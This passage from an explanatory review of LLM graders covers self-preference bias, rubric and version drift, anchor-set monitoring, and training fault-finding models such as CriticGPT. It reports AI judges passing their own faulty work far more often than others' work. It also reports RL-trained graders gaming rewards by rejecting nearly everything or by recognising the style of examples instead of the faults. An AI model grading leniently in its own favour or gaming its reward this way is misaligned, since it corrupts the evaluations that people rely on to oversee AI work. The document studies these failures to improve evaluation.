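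Zhou and colleagues found that strong models' errors are harder for any judge to spot, which explains part of the 20-fold gap. Pombal and colleagues checked this by comparing GPT-5 with one capable model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own failures 5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 7 times as often as GPT-oss-120B's and 12 times as often as Qwen3-235B's. Each comparison used fewer than 250 tests, so the multiples are uncertain, but all three are well above one.

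The size of the bias depends heavily on the task. When the same judges checked whether answers followed simple instructions, such as using no commas, most treated their own failures much like other models' failures. Only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant bias. The bias was also much weaker when judges checked one answer against a rule than when they compared two answers.

On subjective criteria, the bias varied by judge. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations graded against written criteria, GPT-5 inflated its own score by 4.6 points out of 100, relative to how it scored the other models. Gemma 3 4B inflated its own by almost 11. The Llama judges were stricter with their own answers than with others'. The reference verdict was a vote of five models, including one from each judge's family, which would tend to hide some of the bias. When Pombal and colleagues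 removed the judge's own family from the vote, the measured bias of both OpenAI models increased.

Judges were especially lenient toward their own work on criteria about communication and about sending patients to emergency care. They were also slightly more lenient on criteria that describe a fault, where leniency means missing a fault that is present.

### Models trained on the judge's output

A judge may also favour a model that learned from it. Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, called the student. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour students trained on data from a model related to the judge. In the experiments, the judge and the model that wrote the data were the same model, one was derived from the other, or both belonged to the same family. The bias was stronger when the relationship was closer and when a larger share of the student's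 training data was synthetic.

An independent judge is hard to find. A model trained on another's outputs may have a different name and come from a different company, so checking names is not enough to establish that a judge is unrelated to the model it grades. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most current models are related to some degree, because developers train them on one another's outputs or on similar data.

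An experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues fits this view. They fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same set of conversations, and each model's preference for its own answers over the other's fell to about 2 points or less. The models may have come to prefer the same kinds of answers rather than become fairer judges, in which case both could favour their own and each other's answers over those of a model with different training.

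### Recognition, familiarity and shared mistakes

Judges can favour their own work even when it is unlabelled. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested eight models without telling them which text was theirs, and found clear bias in GPT-4. It proposed that judges favour familiar text, meaning text they would have been likely to write.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity explains the bias, using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. They compared each judge's own programs with other models' programs that had equally low perplexity for that judge. Among the programs with the lowest perplexity, the nine open models tested still accepted their own failing programs about 1.5 times as often as other models' failing programs. Familiarity may contribute to the bias, but it doesn't fully explain it for code.

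They also asked the same nine judges whether they had written each program. Judges passed failures in programs they recognised as their own 1.9 times as often as unrelated models' failures. For their own programs that they did not recognise, the ratio was 0.7. This supports Panickssery and colleagues' argument that recognition matters. But a judge may also claim a program as its own because it agrees with the code. A program containing the judge's own misunderstanding would look both correct and familiar, and the judge would pass it because of that misunderstanding rather than because it recognised the program.

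Shared mistakes seem to explain GPT-5's results better. If a model misreads a problem when it writes a program, it may misread the problem the same way when it grades the program. Another model's failure will often come from a different mistake, which is easier for the grader to see.

The two OpenAI models provide some evidence that graders are more lenient towards related models. GPT-oss-120B wrongly passed about 30% of GPT-5's failures, compared with 20% of its own and 3.3% for unrelated models. Recognising its own work can't explain its leniency towards GPT-5. The two models could share a style or similar blind spots, but GPT-5's failures are also harder to spot.

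Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest the same. It strongly preferred other models' answers in Yang, Hu and colleagues' test, yet it passed its own faulty code almost twice as often as it passed faulty code from unrelated models. A general bias toward its own work would not explain both results, but they could occur if the model rates its own style lower and repeats its own misunderstandings when it grades.

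None of these experiments isolates shared mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's, but the replacement usually contained a different mistake. A cleaner test would compare the judge's votes on two models that had made the same mistake. Multiple-choice questions would be a good place to start, since two models often pick the same wrong option.

Unrelated models also share mistakes, as the judges in Jain and colleagues' study did. Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that every model's program had failed, where any approval is an error. Five judges from different families passed the same failures more often than chance would predict. The overlap was modest for code and larger for instruction-following.

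### Disguising the author

Leaving out the author's name can't remove the bias that these studies measured, because most of the judges never saw a name. Changing the writing style reduces the bias somewhat. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same lively style, Llama 3.1 8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. With a humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points.

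The researchers checked that the rewriting preserved the meaning by comparing numerical representations of the texts, but this comparison might miss a changed figure or a dropped condition. This is a serious drawback for a grader that looks for faults, because the rewriting model could fix a mistake or add one.

Disguising the author may also target a bias that isn't there. Roytburg and colleagues revisited an experiment that had tried to reduce self-preference by swapping synonyms and paraphrasing. When they applied their control, two of the three judges they tested no longer showed any self-preference.

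### Reasoning and separate criteria

Asking the judge to reason before it votes reduces undeserved votes for its own answers, but may not reduce self-preference itself. In Chen, Wei and colleagues' mathematics test, Qwen2.5-14B chose its own wrong answer 60% of the time when it voted immediately and 27% when it reasoned first. When Roytburg and colleagues controlled for general errors, they found that the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more after reasoning.

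Pombal and colleagues saw something similar on the instruction-following task. Setting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to low reasoning effort, instead of its default, raised its accuracy from 84% to 92%. But it also began passing its own failures about 1.6 times as often as other models' failures, having previously treated them alike. Higher effort didn't remove the gap. Reasoning is still worthwhile if it reduces total false acceptances, but it doesn't necessarily make comparisons between models fairer.

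Yang, Hu and colleagues instead had the judge choose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This was meant to keep a familiar style from deciding all five. The method cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. LongCat's self-preference fell by 69.9%, from about 31 points to 9, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. The judges still picked clearly better answers about as well as before. The method needs two answers to compare and has not been shown to help a reviewer that sees only one.

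### Another judge, or several

Using a judge from another model family avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, but it is safer only if that judge is good enough. Llama 4 Maverick passed 58% of the failures from unrelated models, while GPT-5 passed 38% of its own. GPT-5's failures would probably have been even harder for Llama to spot. Qwen3-235B showed no self-preference and passed few failures from any model, but its overall accuracy of 65% implies that it rejected nearly half of the correct work.

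Grading with a panel of different models can reduce a model's leniency toward its own failures. Pombal and colleagues combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B in a majority vote. On code, GPT-5 alone had passed its own failures at 20 times the rate at which it passed those of unrelated models. With the panel, the ratio fell to 4.2 for GPT-5's failures and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude's. On the instruction-following task, none of the changes was statistically significant.

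The remaining ratio of 4.2 probably shows that GPT-5's mistakes are hard for all the judges to detect, and that the judges share some blind spots. Self-preference is probably not the main cause, since GPT-5 had only one vote in five.

Running a program provides evidence that doesn't depend on any model's reading of the code. The tests caught all 337 of GPT-5's failures, including the 128 that GPT-5 had approved. When Copilot reviews its own agent's work, tests that the agent did not write are especially valuable, because a model that writes both the program and the tests can misread the task the same way in both.

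## How the standard drifts

The error rates in the earlier sections describe a grader at one time, with one prompt. If its pass rate later falls from 80% to 65%, the work may have become worse or the grader stricter. Rubric drift is a change in the standard a grader actually applies, whether or not anyone has changed the written rubric. It has four main sources: people revise their criteria as they read more work, someone rewords the rubric, earlier items in a session affect how later ones are graded, or a new version of the model grades differently.

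### People revise their criteria

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps people create graders for a model's outputs. Users grade a sample of outputs, and the tool uses their grades to choose between candidate grading prompts and programs. People needed criteria before they could grade, but grading also helped them decide on their criteria, an effect the paper calls "criteria drift". Some criteria seemed to depend on the specific outputs people had seen, so it may be impossible to write a complete rubric in advance.

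Suppose a team labels 200 review comments as helpful or unhelpful. After 50 comments, it decides that correct remarks about trivial matters are unhelpful. The new standard may well be better, but the first 50 labels follow the old one. A grader that applies the new standard will seem to make mistakes on those comments, so the team should relabel them before using them to measure error rates.

### Rewording the rubric

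A rubric's tone can shift scores even when its requirements stay the same. In *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, Pol and Xie (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade ten history essays on a scale from 0 to 6. They used the official rubric, a version that emphasised what essays did well, and one that emphasised what they lacked. Compared with human graders, the models' average score was 0.2 points higher with the positive version and 1.2 points lower with the negative one. With the official wording, about 74% of the scores matched the human ones exactly.

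Ten essays and two models are too few for a precise estimate. Pol and Xie used an automatic measure of text similarity to check that the meaning had stayed the same, which might miss a subtle change in a requirement. Still, 1.2 points is a fifth of the scale. Instructions outside the rubric can also make a grader stricter, as Jin and Chen found with prompts that demanded a repair.

The layout of the rubric also affects scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies biases from the order of the score levels, the labels for the scores, and the score attached to an example answer.

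Adding score levels makes grading harder. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had the open model Qwen2.5-72B grade short science answers. Its accuracy was 76% with two labels and 57% with five. Some decline is inevitable because guessing succeeds less often with five labels, but agreement corrected for chance also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. With five labels, the model was more lenient than the human graders and often marked irrelevant answers as partially correct.

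### One rubric or many criteria

Many developers split a rubric into small criteria, hoping to make grading more objective. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, tested this with five models by comparing a single prompt containing the whole rubric with a set of weighted subcriteria. The table shows the average distance from expert scores, as a share of the scale, for three of the models. One task was to judge how far a response carried out a harmful request, and the other was to grade school essays.

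| Model | Harmful responses, single rubric | Harmful responses, subcriteria | Essays, single rubric | Essays, subcriteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 24% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 20% | 12% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13% | 39% | 14% | 18% |

The single rubric did better in every case, although the difference for GPT-4.1 on essays was negligible. Another model wrote the subcriteria, and the researchers set their weights using synthetic examples, so the result is evidence against automatic decomposition but not against criteria that experts write and weight. The averages don't show whether the subcriteria made the graders stricter or more lenient.

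Dev and colleagues also report that the single rubric reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. The baselines were weaker models that also used a single rubric, so the improvement comes from the stronger models rather than the rubric.

Results for harmful responses were even worse when a model rewrote the rubric in more detail. Four of the five models then had almost the same average error, 43.6% or 43.7%. This would happen if the new prompt made them all give nearly every response the same score.

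Small models may benefit from grading one criterion at a time when experts have already listed the criteria. On biology questions, this method reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error from 26% to 16% and GPT-4o mini's from 18% to 15%, but raised GPT-4.1's from 12% to 14%. Most of these differences are within the margin of error. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports that grading several criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and made the smaller of two judges more likely to decide that a criterion had been met.

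The RAND tests used older models, mostly from OpenAI, and no reasoning models. A team with a newer grader would have to compare the two formats on its own task.

### Earlier items in the same session

To save money, developers often put many items in one prompt. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested whether an item's verdict depends on the other items in the prompt. In random batches of 25, small open models graded 2,000 short science answers and judged whether 2,000 social media comments were harmful. When the items were shuffled into new batches, 11% to 22% of the verdicts changed. For larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, 6% to 15% changed. Trivial edits, such as renaming the item labels, also changed some verdicts, but the share that changed was 4 to 13 percentage points higher with new batches.

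In one case, the model Qwen3-4B marked a student's answer correct when grading it alone. It marked the same answer partially correct in two batches and correct in a third, each time with high confidence.

The models' overall ability to separate good items from bad ones barely changed, so a developer who checked only that would miss the problem. Verdicts are more sensitive than scores because a small change in score can move an item near the threshold across it. Xie and Alanwar calculate that if the batch accounts for 1% of the variation in scores and the threshold is at the median, a new batch will change 4.5% of the verdicts. If the batch accounts for 10% of the variation, a new one will change 14.4%.

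Voting removes only part of the effect. When the models graded each batch in nine different orders and took the majority, 52% to 60% of the changes remained. Batching also shifts the standard consistently. Even the majority verdict from 15 random batches differed from the verdict on the item alone in 8% to 18% of cases. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one at a time and storing the processed instructions for reuse, which recovers most of the savings from batching. On the easier task of deciding whether a review was favourable, a new batch changed only 3% to 4% of the verdicts.

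A grader's earlier verdicts can also influence its later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) had 12 models answer yes-or-no questions about code, forum comments and meals, each either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 other questions with mostly "yes" or mostly "no" answers. The history changed the probability of a "no" by about 5 percentage points on average, and the effect was largest for code review. The effect was about twice as strong for items the model was unsure about, and five earlier questions had as much effect as 50. A history of mostly "no" answers had about 1.5 times the effect of a history of mostly "yes" answers.

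Temkit describes the effect as a pull towards the earlier verdicts, which would make a reviewer that has just rejected several changes more likely to reject the next. But the average it reports is negative, which by its own formula means a shift away from those verdicts, so the direction of the effect is less certain than its size. Temkit left 7% of the answers unclassified, and in the worst case these would reduce the effect to almost nothing.

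Two other experiments suggest that context affects grading. In *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* (2026), scores for student software work shifted significantly when a model graded it all in one chat. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) attached random low scores to answers, as if an earlier judge had given them, and concludes that such scores compromise the next judgement. Little evidence exists yet about much longer sessions, such as an agent reviewing code all day. Starting a new conversation for each item avoids the problem, but the reviewer may lose useful context about the project.

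### New model versions

Essay grading provides clear evidence that versions of a model differ. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs grade 2,377 student essays three times each. Of these, 977 were Brazilian practice essays scored out of 1,000, and 1,400 were in English. Claude Sonnet 4 graded only the Brazilian essays because the provider withdrew access to it partway through the study.

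The models differed greatly in severity, the tendency to score lower than a reference standard. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below. All 12 models' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, from 0.47 to 0.56, so correlation doesn't reveal severity here, as with the proof graders.

Trained people differ much less than models do. On the English essays, the average scores of two human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while those of the most lenient and most severe models differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven models will naturally have a wider range than two people, but after allowing for this, Sunkavalli found 8 to 15 times as much variation among the models as between the human raters.

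The panel included five pairs of older and newer models. The table shows the change in average score on the Brazilian essays and whether agreement with the human scores changed.

| Older and newer model | Change in average score | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
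| Amazon Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

All five shifts in severity were larger than chance would explain. Sunkavalli reached every model through one cloud service, so differences in how the service ran the models may have contributed to the shifts.

One of Sunkavalli's two failed predictions was that a new version would change severity but not agreement, so a team monitoring agreement would miss the change. But agreement also changed in four of the five cases. It was measured with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between scores and so partly reflects severity.

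The other was that differences in severity would distort a ranking of the models by agreement. Correcting for severity made some models swap places, but chance could explain every swap. The test could detect only large effects, so small distortions remain possible.

Severity matters most when a score decides whether something passes. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Brazilian essays had passing human scores but failing scores from Nova Lite, so its false rejection rate was at least 56%. Sunkavalli then estimated Nova Lite's average severity from 100 essays with human scores and corrected for it. This cut wrongly failed essays to 10% of the total but raised wrongly passed ones from 1% to 16%. Total errors fell from 57% to 26%, which is still too many for a grader that decides alone.

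Severity also depends on the rubric. Rewording the Portuguese rubric hardly changed the models' order from strictest to most lenient (rank correlation 0.89), but rewording the English one changed it considerably (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones made some models stricter and others more lenient. A correction measured with one rubric may therefore be wrong for another.

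### Moved origin, changed order and lost resolution

The average score shows only one of the ways in which a new version can differ. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe a grader's score with a simple model:

score = *g*(*w* · *z* + *b*)

The grader assesses the work on each criterion (*z*), gives each criterion a weight (*w*), adds or subtracts a fixed amount (*b*), and converts the result into a score on the scale (*g*). A new version of the grader can change *w*, *b* or *g*.

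Suppose two research proposals are graded on soundness and novelty. Proposal A deserves 8 for soundness and 4 for novelty, and proposal B deserves 5 and 8.

| Grader | Proposal A | Proposal B |
|---|---|---|
| Old version, 70% soundness and 30% novelty | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Moved origin, every score 1 point higher | 7.8 | 6.9 |
| Changed order, 30% soundness and 70% novelty | 5.2 | 7.1 |
| Lost resolution, nearly every proposal gets 6 | 6 | 6 |

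If the only change is that every score has shifted by the same amount, the team can calibrate. In this example, it can subtract 1 from every new score or raise the pass mark by 1.

If a new version of the model ranks proposals in a different order, calibration can't fix this, because two proposals that got the same score from the old version may get different scores from the new one. The team has to regrade everything with the new version or keep using the old one.

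If the grader has lost resolution, its scores no longer contain the information needed to separate good work from bad. Zhang and Yang say that the team should not deploy such a grader. Another prompt may restore some of that information, but the team would have to test the grader with the new prompt before deploying it.

Zhang and Yang had old and new versions of three open models grade the same machine-learning proposals and found a rough example of each failure.

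Qwen 3.6 scored proposals about 0.3 standard deviations more leniently than Qwen 3.5, mainly because the zero point of the scoring scale had moved. Calibration could correct most of the average difference, but it explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

Gemma 4 ordered the proposals differently from Gemma 3. It was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so the shifts mostly cancelled out in the average. Gemma 4 separated sound proposals from flawed ones much more clearly, and its scores matched human reviewers' ratings of soundness more closely than those of the other five models. Despite these improvements, a team could not mix the two models' scores.

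Mistral Small 3.2 distinguished less between proposals than the old version did, giving 93% of them the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, and when the experimenters asked it only to list faults, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. The problem was in turning its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread in scores, but the spread remained at least 42% narrower than the old version's. The model's scores did not bunch together in this way when it reviewed code.

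For a team that selected the top 30% of proposals, switching to the new version would have changed 37% to 59% of the selection. Some of this is noise, because the selection also changes when the same version grades twice. In a separate comparison that measured this noise, switching versions changed an additional 12 to 35 percentage points of the selection beyond the noise.

Some newer versions were stricter and others were more lenient. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, while Qwen 3.6 and Mistral Small 3.2 gave higher average scores than their predecessors. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was more lenient than its cheaper V4 Flash. Sunkavalli's five pairs, which include two successive updates of Claude Sonnet, also changed in both directions.

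Zhang and Yang also tested whether the newer versions graded differently because they knew more. They gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal, but the gap between versions hardly changed. The facts rarely concerned the faults that reviewers had found, so more relevant facts might still narrow it.

### How an anchor set works

An anchor set is a fixed set of items with trusted labels that a team grades repeatedly to see whether the grader has changed. The basic procedure has five steps.

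1. Choose items from the work that the grader will actually see, including good, bad and ordinary examples.
2. Have people label them with the final rubric, and keep them out of the grader's prompt and training data.
3. Grade each item several times in separate conversations to measure the grader's normal variation.
4. Grade the same items again at regular intervals and before adopting a new model or prompt.
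5. Compare the old and new scores item by item, checking the average, the order and the spread.

The anchors stay the same, so if their scores change by more than the normal variation, the grader must have changed. Suppose last month's average score was 7.0 for submissions and 6.0 for anchors. The table shows four possible results this month, assuming that any change in the grader affects all scores equally.

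| Submissions | Anchors | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | 6.0 | The submissions got worse by 0.9 |
| 6.1 | 5.1 | The grader became stricter by 0.9 |
| 6.1 | 5.6 | The grader became stricter by 0.4 and the submissions got worse by 0.5 |
| 7.0 | 6.9 | The grader became more lenient by 0.9 and the submissions got worse by 0.9 |

In the last case, a team that watched only the submissions would see no change at all.

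### How many anchors to use

A small set of essays can reveal a large shift in severity. Sunkavalli found that grading the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Using the same essays cancels out differences in their quality, but the change in score still varied between essays, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points depending on the pair of models. The average change over 20 essays therefore has a standard error of about 10 to 23 points, which is small enough to detect a shift of 125 points but not the 19-point shift between the two versions of Claude Opus. Detecting that shift took about 100 essays.

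Checking the order and the spread takes more work. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the graders. Their main set had 48 anchors, including 12 sound and 12 flawed proposals, and they estimate that about 24 are enough if the new version works normally. The audit asks three questions in this order:

| Question | Warning sign | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the grader lost resolution? | More than half the scores are the same, or sound and flawed items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Do not use it |
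| Has the order changed? | The two versions agree less with each other than either does with itself | Grade everything again or keep the old version |
| Has the origin moved? | More than 10% of pass-or-fail verdicts change | Calibrate |

Zhang and Yang settled the rules after seeing some of their data, then applied them unchanged to the GPT and DeepSeek pairs. In both cases, the audit found that the new version still worked but needed calibration.

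The anchors were less reliable for measuring the size of the change. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors and changed 12.5% of the verdicts. On 220 other proposals, it was 0.73 standard deviations stricter and changed 33% of the verdicts. Calibrating with the anchors reduced the share of changed verdicts on those proposals to 19%. The Gemma anchors instead overstated the average shift. If a result is close to a threshold, the team should therefore grade a larger sample of ordinary submissions before deciding.

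### Monitoring a grader continuously

A provider can change a model without announcing it, so a team may need to check the anchors all the time. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a method for products whose outputs an LLM grades continuously. The grader scores one anchor for every five incoming items. One alarm monitors the gap between the grader's anchor scores and the human labels, and another monitors incoming work for a fall in quality.

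If only the second alarm goes off, the method attributes the change to the product. If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within a set number of items after the second, the method attributes the change to the grader. The waiting period is necessary because a stricter grader also lowers the scores of incoming work and may trigger the second alarm first. If both the grader and the product have changed, the method still attributes the change to the grader, because its scores for the product are unreliable until the team corrects them.

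The anchor alarm works like a series of bets. A stake starts at 1, then rises if a new anchor score moves the gap in the direction of the bet and falls if it doesn't. If the grader has not changed, the bets are fair, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. With five criteria, each with one stake for stricter grading and one for more lenient grading, the total risk of a false alarm across the ten stakes is at most 10%.

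This guarantee holds however often the team checks. Li compared the method with the common practice of running an ordinary significance test after every new score. With a 5% threshold, the ordinary test raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams of assistant replies in which nothing had changed. Each test has only a small chance of a false alarm, but the chance of at least one grows over hundreds of tests.

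Li then made two real changes to the grader, using 200 anchors. When a prompt told the grader to score more strictly, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in 110 of 120 runs on assistant replies and in every run on summaries. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, average scores rose by no more than 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method detected this change in all 60 runs on assistant replies and 50 of 60 on summaries, but typically needed about 500 items. It never attributed the change to the product, partly because the alarm for incoming work responds only to lower scores, and the new grader gave higher ones.

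With only 50 anchors and one anchor score for every 20 items, the method detected the switch to Gemini 3.5 Flash in 7% of runs. In a test with an artificially harsher grader, the method with the same small set wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs, because the alarm for incoming work went off long before the anchor alarm. A team that checks incoming work more intensively also has to check its anchors more often.

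Anchors also can't show whether the standard is still right. If people revise their criteria, as EvalGen's users did, a grader that follows the new rubric may score badly against the old labels. The team then has to relabel the anchors and measure the grader against them again.

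## Training a model to find faults and say no

Teams that use an off-the-shelf model as a grader have to accept its standard or try to change it with a prompt. A developer can also train a model specifically to grade, usually in four steps.

1. Collect work that people or tests have labelled good or bad, ideally with a description of each fault.
2. Have the model write an analysis of each item, ending in a verdict.
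3. Reward the analyses whose verdicts match the labels.
4. Adjust the model so that rewarded analyses become more likely, and repeat.

This is a form of reinforcement learning (RL). Most of the recent graders described below learned through an RL method called GRPO or a close relative, in which the model grades the same item several times. Training then makes the attempts with above-average rewards for the group more likely and the others less likely. If every attempt receives the same reward, the model learns nothing from that item.

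Some models need examples to imitate before RL can start. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that their untrained mathematics models often repeated the instructions instead of writing a critique. The researchers gave another small model the correct answers, had it write critiques, and kept those that reached the right verdict. People who checked two samples of 30 judged 80% and 77% of the critiques sound. The grader therefore also learned from critiques that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning, which made up about a fifth of the total.

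### Where the bad examples come from

Reliably labeled examples of bad work are scarcer than examples of good work, which developers can easily collect from textbooks, official solutions and tested code. Developers get the bad examples in three main ways.

Developers can insert faults into good work. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) altered working Python functions at a single point, for example by changing *n* − 1 to *n* − 2. The developer then knows exactly where the fault is, but the fault may not resemble the mistakes people and models really make.

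To train a model to find faults, developers can collect failed attempts by models, which contain natural mistakes but need someone to label them. They can also use past human rejections, such as the conference decisions that Konan and colleagues used to train PaperScorer. Those labels already exist, but they carry over the reviewers' inconsistency and cover only faults that people noticed.

If good and bad examples come from different places, a grader can earn rewards by recognising the source instead of finding the fault. The training data in *ProofVerifier*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), shows how this could happen. About a third of its 20,904 mathematical proofs are bad. All 3,688 official solutions are good, and so are 94% of the versions GPT-5-mini produced by rewording official solutions to olympiad problems. But 89% of the proofs were bad when DeepSeek-R1 filled in steps that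 the researchers had hidden from solutions to the USA Mathematical Olympiad. About a fifth of all the bad proofs were refusals or empty answers, which a grader can reject without understanding any mathematics.

Training on this data raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 71.6% to 76.8%. But when the researchers rewrote the test proofs in the style of a forum, a textbook or a research article, the gain was only 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points. This suggests the model had partly learned the style of the examples, although rewriting a proof can also change whether it is correct.

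Variety in the training examples helps. When Yang, Wang and colleagues removed the variety in how models had produced the proofs, accuracy fell to 69.9%, below that of the untrained model. That change also removed two-thirds of the data, but the amount of data can't explain the whole loss, because restricting which models wrote the proofs removed almost as much and still left accuracy at 74.1%.

To label the proofs, three models gave five judgements on each, and the researchers kept a proof only if all five agreed. People then checked samples from each source and agreed with 94.3% of the labels in the sources they accepted. This took less than 100 hours of human work instead of an estimated 1,200 or more. But if all three models miss a subtle fault, the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as good. The method also discards the proofs that the models disagree about, which are probably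 the most instructive.

### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, an early fault-finding model, mainly on bugs inserted into code. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, added subtle bugs and described each one as if they had caught it in a review (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). To avoid easy bugs, they ran an existing critic on the altered code and aimed for bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

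The contractors then compared four critiques of the code, three from models and one made from their own bug descriptions. They rated each critique on whether it caught the inserted bug, covered all the serious problems, and contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and on how helpful it was overall. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT by a similar method.

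Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with natural errors. CriticGPT also caught more inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. A version trained without inserted bugs did much worse, even at finding natural bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for, so the reward model learned from less consistent ratings.

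CriticGPT could catch more bugs by making more claims, but more of those claims were then false. OpenAI controlled this with a search that generated 28 possible critiques and chose the one with the highest total of:

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose one critique has two comments and scores 1.0, while another has five and scores 0.4. A bonus of 0.1 per comment raises the scores to 1.2 and 0.9, so the shorter critique ranks first. A bonus of 0.3 raises them to 1.6 and 1.9, so the longer one does. OpenAI could favor shorter or longer critiques by changing the bonus, without retraining the model. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote critiques about as thorough as its own but with fewer invented bugs, partly because they deleted some of its comments.

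OpenAI also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second contractor judged it serious enough to substantially lower the rating in 24% of cases. Second contractors who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and reading the critique may have influenced the contractors.

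CriticGPT gives no pass-or-fail verdict, and its main tests used only code with known bugs, so they can't show how often it would wrongly reject sound code.

### Why "always reject" can pay

Training a grader to give verdicts creates a different problem. Suppose 75% of the training items are bad and each correct verdict earns one point. The middle column below shows the average reward for each of four graders, and the last column shows it after the developer gives good and bad items equal total weight.

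| Grader | One point per correct verdict | Equal weight for good and bad items |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Passes everything | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Right on 70% of good items and 70% of bad ones | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Right on 90% of good items and 90% of bad ones | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If three-quarters of the items are bad, a model that reads the work and is right 70% of the time earns less reward than one that rejects everything without reading. To beat "always reject", the share of good items that a grader passes must be more than three times the share of bad items that it misses. For example, a grader that misses 20% of the bad items has to pass more than 60% of the good ones.

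When Yang, Guo and colleagues trained a model on one dataset in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong, it quickly learned to reject nearly everything.

A model that has reached this state is hard to correct. Bottman and Oblomkov show that under a common version of GRPO, the average push that an item gives towards one verdict is:

(*n* − 1) × *h* × (1 − *h*) × (average reward for rejecting − average reward for accepting)

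Here *n* is the number of attempts at the item and *h* is the model's probability of rejecting it. With eight attempts and a one-point difference in reward between the verdicts, the push is 1.75 when *h* is 50% but only 0.07 when *h* is 99%. A model that rejects almost everything rarely accepts a good item, so it rarely receives the higher reward for doing so.

### Balancing and weighting the classes

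The simplest remedy is to train on equal numbers of good and bad items, which solved the problem for Yang, Guo and colleagues. *SCI-Verifier* (2025), which trains graders for scientific answers, and *CoVerRL* (2026), which trains them for reasoning problems, also balance the two classes. But if only 250 of 1,000 items are good, the developer has to discard 500 bad ones or find more good ones. A model trained this way also judges work as if half of it were bad, which is rarely true in use, so the team still has to choose a threshold afterwards.

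Weighting the rewards keeps all the data. In the example, the developer could give 2 points for accepting a good item and ⅔ of a point for rejecting a bad one. The average reward is then the balanced accuracy that Collot and colleagues recommend for choosing a judge. But each good item counts three times as much as each bad one, so a wrong label on a good item is three times as harmful.

Standard GRPO also cancels these weights. It divides the rewards on each item by their spread, so tripling every reward for that item changes nothing. The developer has to leave out the division or apply the weight to the item's whole update.

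The weights can also reflect how much harm each mistake does. *ReCrit* (2026) trains a model that can revise its solutions after criticism. The model gets the largest reward for correcting a wrong solution, a smaller reward for keeping a right one, a small penalty for failing to fix a wrong one, and the largest penalty for making a right one wrong. The developer has to decide before training how serious each mistake is.

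### When only one verdict can be proved

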